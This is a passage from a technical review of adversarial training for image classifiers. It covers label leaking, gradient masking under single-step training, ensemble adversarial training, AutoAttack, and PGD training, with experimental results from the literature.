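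Even the two targeted methods showed signs of leaking. As the FGSM perturbation grew from 2/255 to 8/255, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5% for the network trained with random targets, and from 72.9% to 76.2% for the network trained with step l.l. The FGSM test used true labels to make its perturbations, but neither network had been trained on perturbations made that way. Kurakin and colleagues attributed similar rises in their other tests of step l.l. training to label leaking.

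Training with the predicted label raised accuracy under FGSM by only three points over training on clean images alone. The small gain is surprising because the method differs from FGSM only on images that the network misclassifies. On those images, FGSM's perturbation contains information about the correct label instead of the network's wrong prediction. This could explain why FGSM leaks more, but not why training with the predicted label gave almost no robustness even to a one-step attack, which Kurakin and colleagues do not explain.

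Vivek and colleagues disagreed with the advice to avoid true labels in training. They argued that training needs strong attacks. On CIFAR-100, FGSM reduced accuracy more than either targeted method, both for an ordinary network and for networks trained with each of the three attacks. They kept the true label and instead computed some of the perturbations on earlier copies of the network.

### Random starts and repeated steps

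Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, tested the choice of label separately from another remedy, a random start. An attack with a random start moves the image to a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, takes the full step and clips the result back to the allowed range. They trained six CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, using three attacks, each with and without a random start. The first attack was FGSM, the second targeted the least likely class, and the third targeted the "most confusing" class, the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability.

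| Training attack | Random start | Clean | FGSM | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely target | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely target | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing target | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing target | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

Without a random start, the network trained on the least likely target leaked labels almost as badly as the one trained with FGSM. FGSM training with a random start still used the true label, but it made the network substantially resistant to the seven-step attack. The most confusing target attack also needs the true label to exclude that class, yet training with it prevented label leaking even without a random start. Hiding the true label during training was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary in these experiments.

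The strength of the attack also mattered. The network trained with FGSM and random starts had 55.8% accuracy against FGSM, 55.4% against the most confusing target, and 75.5% against the least likely target. Wang and Zhang suggest that the least likely class is a weak target because a small change can rarely turn an image into something very different. This could explain why, of the three methods with random starts, training with the least likely target gave the lowest accuracy against the seven-step attack.

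When Wang and Zhang started the test attack on the leaking FGSM network from a random point, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 68.6%. On FGSM examples made with an undefended network, its accuracy was 56.2%, about the same as on clean images. The altered images therefore helped the network much less when the attack computed its gradient at a different point, and not at all when the gradient came from a different network.

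A random start probably helps because a real network's gradient changes from one starting point to another, which makes the perturbation harder to predict. The added noise alone doesn't explain the benefit. In the linear example, clipping after the step leaves about three quarters of the average change in each pixel, so the pattern would still shift $p \cdot x$ by about 72, or five times the variation among clean images.

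This protection weakens at larger budgets. Wang and Zhang found that leaking returned on CIFAR-10 at budgets such as 12/255 and 16/255. It also occurred on ImageNet at 16/255, so they switched to two steps there. At 16/255, He and colleagues tried using seven steps of PGD to find a starting point for the single FGSM step. Training became less stable, and resistance to multi-step attacks still eventually collapsed.

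Kurakin and colleagues reported that leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because repeated steps produce more varied and less predictable changes. Each new gradient depends on where the previous step ended, so the final change is no longer a simple function of the label and one gradient. But the steps have to be small. When He and colleagues trained with PGD at 16/255 and a step size of 12/255 or more, adding steps did not prevent the collapse.

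### Leaking without true labels in training

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) questioned whether true labels were the cause of label leaking in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They trained a 110-layer network on clean and step l.l. images from CIFAR-10, much as Kurakin and colleagues had done with ImageNet. The network correctly classified 92.3% of clean images and 95.2% of FGSM examples at 16/255. They concluded that leaking is a natural result of adversarial training and can always happen when the training examples come from one-step attacks.

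Na and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. Using 128 test images and smaller, 20-layer networks, they compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version. For a network trained with step l.l., the average correlation was slightly negative for perturbations of 1/255 to 3/255. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, moving further along the first lowers the loss, so the attack begins to help the network. They also found that the gradients at the step l.l. and FGSM versions of the same image were strongly correlated, which could explain why training on one attack affects the network's response to the other.

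However, the FGSM test examples still used the true labels, which were absent only from training. When Na and colleagues tested the 110-layer network with step l.l. at the same budget, accuracy was 90.7%, slightly below clean accuracy. Their result shows that a network can learn to exploit the label without having seen true-label perturbations in training, but it doesn't show that accuracy can exceed the clean level when the test attack doesn't use the true label.

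The two explanations are compatible. In the worked example, the network recovers the label because its slope reverses partway along the step, and Na and colleagues measured this same reversal. Their correlations are weak evidence by themselves, since the average was only slightly negative and varied widely between images. The random-label test of He and colleagues is more convincing, because the network followed the label in the perturbation even when that label contradicted the picture.

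Mądry and colleagues describe the effect more generally, as overfitting. They argue that FGSM produces a "very restricted set" of examples, so a network can learn to handle those without resisting other changes. They saw this at large budgets, where FGSM-trained networks did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, and training on them works reasonably well. The overfitting explanation fits Wang and Zhang's results better than one based only on the true label, because their random starts gave the network more varied examples while leaving the label in place.

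### Testing without the label

Kurakin and colleagues advise against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label. They recommend using the network's predicted label instead, or an attack that moves the whole set of predicted probabilities away from those for the clean image. Either way, the perturbation contains no information about the correct label beyond what the network could already get from the clean image.

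This removes the anomaly but not necessarily the false robustness. On images that the network classifies correctly, the change is the same as before, so the network can still exploit it. Suppose all the clean images in the worked example have $r$ close to zero. A one-step attack with the predicted label would then leave every prediction unchanged. Measured robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy, which looks plausible, even though half the step is enough to make the network classify many of the ships as frogs.

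A multi-step test exposes label leaking even when it uses the true label. The seven-step attack in Wang and Zhang's experiments used the true label and reduced the accuracy of both leaking networks to zero. In the worked example, an attack that takes small steps from the original ship follows the slope down to $r = -48$, where the slope reverses. The attack stays near that point, so it never reaches the region where the perturbation reveals the label.

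Removing the true label from the training attack also has a limited effect. The perturbations no longer reveal the right answer, but the network can still do well by fitting the points its own gradient supplies, or by making the loss surface curve so sharply near the data that the gradient points the attack in the wrong direction. In both cases the loss can stay high elsewhere in the allowed region, which is why the step l.l. network of Kurakin and colleagues was no more accurate under its own attack than on clean images, yet kept only 3.0% accuracy under the iterative version.

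## How single-step training teaches a model to weaken the attack

Kurakin and colleagues' accuracy figures did not show whether their step l.l. network had learned to classify the examples the step produced or training had made the step itself less harmful. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined the network's gradients and the examples they produce, and concluded that training had weakened the attack.

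### Two ways to reach a low training loss

One-step adversarial training minimises the average of

$$L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

The weights $\theta$ determine both the gradient that selects the altered image and the loss at that image. Training can therefore lower the training loss either by reducing the worst-case loss or by changing the gradient so that the single step produces a less harmful image.

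Tramèr and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of global minimum. At a robust minimum, no allowed change to the input produces a high loss. At a degenerate minimum, the linear approximation fits the loss so badly that the attack finds only harmless inputs, although harmful ones remain in the allowed box. The training loss is equally low in both cases. The degenerate minimum is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer help find adversarial examples that still exist.

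The degenerate minimum is probably easier to reach because it requires low loss at only a few points in the box. Training also doesn't have to search for ways to weaken the attack. Each update lowers the loss at the point computed from the current gradient, and nothing in the objective keeps the loss low elsewhere.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the attacker can move an image a distance $t$ along one direction, with $t$ between 0 and 8, and that the loss is

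$$L(t) = 0.1 + 0.2\,t(8 - t).$$

At $t = 0$ the slope is 1.6, so the linear approximation is $0.1 + 1.6t$.

| $t$ | Linear approximation | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 12.9 | 0.1 |

A one-step attack moves the full distance of 8, where the approximation predicts a loss of 12.9. The true loss there is 0.1, the same as at the start, and the network still gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. An attack with steps of 2 reaches $t = 2$ and then $t = 4$, where it stops because the slope is zero. The loss there is 3.3, and the probability of the correct label is about 4%.

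A network with a loss of 0.1 at every $t$ would be robust, but it would have the same one-step training loss as this one. Adding clean images to the training data would not help, because the loss at $t = 0$ is 0.1 in both networks. Training on multi-step examples would help, because it would lower the loss at $t = 4$.

Varying the length of the single step would also expose the peak in this example. But Kurakin and colleagues varied the length by changing the budget, and their network was about equally accurate under step l.l. at every budget they tested. The harmful points in their network must therefore lie mostly off the line that the step follows, and a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions leaves plenty of room for them there. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane defined by the network's own FGSM direction and a perpendicular direction from another Inception network.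 The surface curved sharply near the image, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss farther away.

### Measurements on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues measured how much the attack had weakened by comparing the loss from one step with the loss from an iterative attack on 1,000 test images. On average, step l.l. reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained version. The iterative attack may have missed the maximum loss, so the percentages of that maximum could be lower.

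The direction of the step had also become less useful. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) was only 0.13 on the ordinary network and fell to 0.02 after adversarial training.

Meanwhile, the average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so training can't have produced the overall result by flattening the loss around each image. Flattening it throughout the box would make the network robust, and flattening it only very close to the image would leave the attack with almost no gradient to follow, but either change would reduce the gradient norm. The loss must therefore rise steeply in some direction near the image and then bend, much as it does in the one-dimensional example, where an initial slope of 1.6 leads back to a loss of 0.1. Because the norm is an average, the loss could still be flat around some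 images.

Transfer attacks provided independent evidence. Tramèr and colleagues used step l.l. with a budget of 16/256 on 10,000 test images and measured these error rates:

| Network used to compute the attack | Error of ordinary Inception v3 | Error of adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.6% | 35.6% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 36.4% | 26.6% |
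| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |

The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of the examples computed from its own gradients and 36.3% of those computed on Inception v4. The first attack is white-box and should have been the stronger one. Adversarial training had reduced the error on white-box examples by 43 percentage points, but the error on examples from Inception v4 by only 7.5.

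These figures still don't rule out that the network had memorised how to handle its own examples, so Tramèr and colleagues also tested those examples on networks that had never received adversarial training. One of these, Inception v4, misclassified 39.2% of the examples from the ordinary Inception v3 but only 31.1% of those from the adversarially trained one. Inception v4 could not have memorised either set, so the examples from the adversarially trained network must have been weaker. Adversarial training doesn't seem to have this effect in general, since Carlini and colleagues recommend PGD-trained networks as a strong source of transfer attacks.

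The masking varied between images. For 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular changes that followed the gradient and caused an error. On the adversarially trained network, at budgets of 10/256 and 16/256, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others.

### Masking without label leaking

A network can reach a low loss on one-step examples by reading the label from the perturbation, but masking can also occur without this label leaking. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained with the predicted label to avoid leaking. FGSM's loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss still fell from 17% to 0% in one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% in another.

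A network made only of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, was less affected. The loss from FGSM was 49% of the loss from the iterative attack before adversarial training and 16% afterwards. Tramèr and colleagues found that this network stayed close to linear, which makes a misleading gradient less likely. In another architecture, FGSM's share fell from 25% to 8% when input pixels were randomly deleted during training, compared with a fall from 23% to 1% without deletion. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the deletions made the training examples more varied. But the benefit depended on the architecture, and they didn't use the method on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it significantly reduced accuracy there.

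### A random step before the gradient

If the gradient is misleading mainly very close to the original image, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack called R+FGSM, which first moves every coordinate by $\alpha$ in a random direction and then uses the rest of the budget for a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)),$$

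where $z$ is a vector of random normal values. The attack still computes only one gradient. In their ImageNet tests, they set $\alpha = \epsilon/2$ and used the step l.l. version. With this choice, a coordinate moves by the full $\epsilon$ if the random and gradient signs agree, and returns to its original value if they disagree. About half the coordinates should therefore end up unchanged, a large handicap if the original gradient were reliable.

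These are the error rates at a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The random step strengthened the attack on every network, but by far the most on the adversarially trained Inception v3, where it added 38 points. On that network, the attack with the random step did more damage than one with two gradient steps, which means the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. But on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, a second gradient step helped more than the random step.

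Training on R+FGSM examples did not solve the problem in their experiment. An MNIST network trained this way classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of PGD-20 examples. In the 2020 revision of their paper, they note that Wong and colleagues later made a similar method work by tuning the sizes of the random and gradient steps.

### Training on other networks' examples

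The degenerate minimum exists because the network's own weights determine its training attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this dependence with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other fixed, pre-trained networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples by changing its own gradients, and they should still be reasonably damaging because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

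For each batch, the algorithm chose at random between the current network and one of the fixed ones, and replaced half of the images with step l.l. examples computed on that network. For testing, Tramèr and colleagues computed examples on three networks that they hadn't used in training, using five one-step and iterative attacks. The last column gives the highest error that any of these transfer attacks caused at 16/256:

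| Network and training | Clean error | White-box step l.l. error | Highest transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks added | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks added | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
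| Inception ResNet v2, own examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks added | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding two fixed networks reduced the highest transfer error by about seven points for both architectures. Adding a third network barely changed that error for Inception v3 but raised the white-box error by 13 points, because fewer of the training examples came from the network's own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that separating the attack from the network during training helped more than variety among the fixed networks.

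The Inception ResNet v2 placed first among 70 submissions in the first round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. It averaged 95.3% accuracy on a deliberately easy set of ImageNet images against transfer attacks, which competitors had computed without querying it. But a stronger transfer attack published in 2020 reduced the same network's accuracy to 22%.

Ensemble training reduced gradient masking. Step l.l. reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss on the Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks and 18% on the one trained with three, compared with 7% on the one trained only on its own examples. Two gradient steps also became more effective than a random step followed by one gradient step, as expected when gradients are informative. However, the networks were still about as vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks and to R+step l.l. as the network trained only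 on its own examples.

This is consistent with the training examples, in which the fixed networks supplied only a few damaging points for each image. An attacker with the finished network can compute new points that target its particular weaknesses, and less masking makes this easier. Tramèr and colleagues also adapted a result from learning theory to bound the error against attacks unseen in training. The bound depends on how much a new attack differs from the training attacks, so it offers little assurance against an attack designed for the finished network.

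### Masking by design

One-step training produces gradient masking unintentionally, through learning, while other defences have it built in. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner call this obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence might round pixel values, so that the gradient doesn't exist, or add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time. It might also pass the image through so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

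Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly within the original threat models. When a defence included a step that barely changed the image but had no usable gradient, they ran the step normally and ignored it when computing the gradient. For defences that used randomness, they averaged gradients over many random draws. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks on it succeeded on some images but did not disprove its reported robustness.

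### Comparing attacks of known strength

Some attackers are stronger than others by definition. An attacker who can take a hundred steps can also stop after one, and one with access to the target network can also use adversarial examples made on another network. If the attack that should be stronger leaves the model with higher accuracy, that attack is failing and the measured robustness is unreliable.

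Taking more steps is the most direct test for one-step masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that accuracy doesn't fall further. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although attacking one defence took a million. They also recommend restarting from random points, and note that at least ten starts worked well in earlier research. Restarts help when the gradient is misleading at the original image, or when an attack stops at a low peak of the loss. But an attack can converge because its step size is poor or it has no gradient, and more steps or restarts won't necessarily reveal this.

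Researchers still miss cases where a multi-step attack does less damage than a single-step one, although it should do more. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that the published evaluation of a defence called Sabre gave higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. The evaluation also included no gradient-free attacks.

Transfer attacks don't use the target's gradients, so they can reveal gradient masking even when it has defeated every white-box attack a tester has tried. Carlini and colleagues suggest computing them on the same network without its defence. If a transfer attack beats the white-box attack, as it did for the adversarially trained Inception v3, something is wrong with the white-box attack. However, a transfer attack's failure is very little evidence that a network is robust. The ensemble-trained networks resisted most transferred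 examples but remained vulnerable to attackers who had their weights.

Increasing the budget tests whether an attack works at all. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, used this test on a 20-layer network. Every iterative attack that relied on cross-entropy left the network with some accuracy, 16% in one case, even at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image. The paper treats this as evidence of gradient masking and refines the attack's loss function to overcome it. Passing the test is weaker evidence of the opposite, because gradients can be useful far from an image and misleading close to it.

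Attacks that don't use gradients range from random guessing to efficient searches. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images. If this finds an adversarial example where PGD found none, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence against masking, because random changes rarely do much damage. Better searches estimate the slope from small changes in the network's confidence, or use only the predicted label, which makes them harder to block but much slower. It is not unusual for an attack to need more than 100,000 queries. Randomised defences can also defeat these searches, because the output changes even when the input doesn't.

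### The components of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines several of these tests and fixes their settings in advance. Croce and Hein chose four attacks that tend to fail on different networks:

| Component | How it searches | Largest gap to the best component |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 gradient steps with an adaptive step size | 89 points |
| APGD with targeted DLR | The same search, directed at nine wrong classes in turn | 12 points |
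| Targeted FAB | Gradient steps towards the smallest change that alters the label | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random changes over 5,000 queries, without gradients | 70 points |

The last column shows how much robustness a tester could overestimate by using that component alone on the deterministic networks in their study.

APGD is a version of PGD that begins with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This reduces the risk that a badly chosen step size will make a network look robust.

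Cross-entropy causes a different problem, because its gradient can round to zero when the correct class's score is far above the others. A network converts its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If the correct class's logit is 10 higher than another class's, the other class's probability is at most about 0.00005. Multiplying every logit by 20 leaves the predictions unchanged but increases the gap to 200, and the smaller probability falls to about $10^{-87}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. When this happens to every wrong class, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the input. This masking comes from a flat loss, unlike the masking in the adversarially trained Inception v3.

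The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one gap between logits by another. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while the targeted DLR version left none.

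FAB and Square Attack make the set of attacks more varied. FAB looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss within a fixed perturbation limit, and it can succeed on some networks with masked gradients. But it failed completely on one CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy stayed at the clean level of 79.28%. On the same network, targeted DLR reduced accuracy to 32.34% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Square Attack's stronger result indicates gradient masking. All four attacks together reduced accuracy to 18.50%. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on most of the MNIST networks, but it was usually weaker than the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

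Defences that use randomness need a modified version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and left out FAB, because it stops so close to the boundary between classes that a small random change can undo its effect. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than the ultimate attack.

### What passing the tests can hide

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients, which correspond to the comparisons above: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size sometimes fail, random sampling finds adversarial examples, and larger perturbation budgets don't make attacks more successful. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but some later papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound.

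In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. They trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255. Under PGD-10, one version of the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%, but the apparent gain came from noisy gradients. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step to cancel out the randomness, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise.

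AutoAttack has since become the usual starting point for testing defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool for RobustBench, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adopts it because so many earlier defences relied on masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) runs it at four perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, which also shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows.

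*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, relies mainly on FGSM and PGD rather than AutoAttack, because AutoAttack reduces nearly every network without adversarial robustness to below 10% accuracy. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. FGSM and PGD may show differences between ordinary networks more clearly, but they are poorly suited to ruling out gradient masking because both depend on the target's gradients.

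New forms of masking continue to appear. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, cites evidence that some settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, produce masking and inflated scores. It also describes defences that clean the input with an image-generating model, for which standard tools had computed the wrong gradients. It finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems. Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should ask why existing attacks might fail against a particular defence and design a new attack accordingly, because standard attacks use settings suited to the defences they were developed on.

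## Projected gradient descent as the inner maximisation

Networks trained on one-step examples can look robust but fail against multi-step attacks, so an obvious remedy is to train on multi-step examples instead. Mądry and colleagues did this with projected gradient descent (PGD). They argued that PGD solves the inner maximisation well enough for training, and that the weight gradient at the point it finds is the right one to use. Later work has challenged parts of both arguments, but the method has held up well.

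### The algorithm

Take a batch of labelled images, a budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $K$. One round of PGD training goes as follows:

1. Move each image to a random point in its box, $x^0 = x + u$, with every $u_i$ drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
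3. Clip every coordinate to the range from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, and then to the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken $K$ steps.
5. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights at the final images $x^K$, using the true labels, and take an ordinary training step.

The weights stay fixed until step 5. Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

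where $\Pi$ is the projection that gives the method its name. It replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside. For a box, this is the same as clipping each coordinate separately.

Each step is a small FGSM step. It maximises a linear approximation of the loss that only has to hold within $\alpha$ per coordinate instead of $\epsilon$, and the next step uses a new approximation. Using the sign also fixes the step's length regardless of the gradient's size, which Mądry and colleagues say makes the step size easier to choose. The random start distinguishes PGD from the basic iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues, which starts at the clean image. During training, one random start per image is enough, because each image comes up many times and the attack starts from a new point each time.

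For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Suppose that one red value in an image is 120, so it may range from 112 to 128, and that the random start moves it to 123. It might then change like this:

| Step | Sign of gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 4 | + | 130 | 128 |
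| 5 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 6 | − | 124 | 124 |
| 7 | − | 122 | 122 |

The sign can change at step 5 because the gradient for this value depends on all 3,072 values in the image, and the others have also changed. If the gradient at the original image were positive, FGSM would set the value to 128 and leave it there. PGD can reverse direction, and it can finish inside the box instead of on its edge.

Seven steps of 2 cover a distance of 14, less than the box's width of 16. A value that starts below 114 therefore can't reach 128, but one that starts at 120 reaches it in four steps. Each round needs seven gradients with respect to the images and one with respect to the weights, while ordinary training needs only the weight gradient.

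### What PGD training achieved in 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

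FGSM training produced label leaking and no resistance to PGD. PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 42 points. The PGD-trained network also passes one of the tests for gradient masking, which adds a random step before computing the gradient in a one-step attack. The random step weakened the attack on this network but made it much stronger on the Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues trained on one-step examples. So the PGD-trained network's gradient at the original image still points in a useful direction for the attack.

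Croce and Hein later measured the PGD-trained model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 44.04%, so three years of stronger attacks lowered the earlier estimates by only two or three points.

The MNIST results were better, even with a budget of 0.3. The network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. After training with 40 PGD steps of 0.01, it reached 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy under PGD depended on how long the attack ran and how many random starts it used:

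| Steps | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The 89.3% was the lowest accuracy under any attack they tried.

MNIST is unusually easy to defend because a network can learn to threshold its pixels. The trained network's first layer had 32 filters, but it used only three of them, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax - b)$ for one pixel, so it outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, and a threshold above that cancels the change. Accuracy fell sharply at budgets a little above 0.3. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so thresholding them would also erase much of the picture.

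Mądry and colleagues also tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

### A hundred thousand restarts

To test whether PGD often stops at a poor local maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. They continued each run until the loss stopped rising, and did this for both normally trained and PGD-trained networks.

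For each image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without extreme outliers, and they were much lower for the PGD-trained networks. However, the runs reached peaks about as far apart as two random points in the box would be, which for CIFAR-10 is a typical difference of 6.5/255 in every colour value. The changes they made to the image were also nearly perpendicular to each other. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

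From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every attack of this kind. They compared this to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

The experiment is good evidence that one run of PGD usually does about as well as another, but weaker evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. If some higher peak attracted more than about 0.003% of random starts, 100,000 runs would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. They could easily have missed a peak that attracts fewer, and in a space with thousands of dimensions even a very high peak may attract almost none. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist. Ten images are also a small sample of two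 datasets.

Similar losses don't guarantee similar predictions either. With 100 steps, adding 19 more starts lowered MNIST accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%, so the network classified about 250 of the 10,000 test digits correctly under the single run but not under the repeated attack. When the network is close to changing its answer, a slightly higher loss is enough to change it. Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver found a gap of almost ten points on MNIST, which shows that PGD can miss many damaging changes. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, because the solver doesn't follow gradients.

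The conjecture also has to be limited to certain networks and losses. On one CIFAR-10 network, for example, APGD failed on most images with cross-entropy but succeeded on all of them with the targeted DLR loss. The runs of a failing attack can all end at similar losses, so clustering of the final losses can't rule out gradient masking. The small drop in accuracy under AutoAttack is better evidence for the conjecture, at least for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, because AutoAttack varies the loss and the search method as well as the starting point.

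### Why training uses the gradient at the worst input

For one labelled image, adversarial training tries to lower the worst-case loss

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Changing the weights affects $\phi$ in two ways. It changes the loss at the current worst input, and it can change which input is worst. Step 5 of the algorithm ignores the second effect.

Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is correct. The set $S$ must be compact, which a box is. The loss must be differentiable in the weights for every allowed $\delta$, and its gradient must vary continuously with both the weights and $\delta$. Then, if the weights move in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss initially changes at the rate

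$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every $\delta$ that attains the maximum. If there is only one such change, $\delta^*$, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

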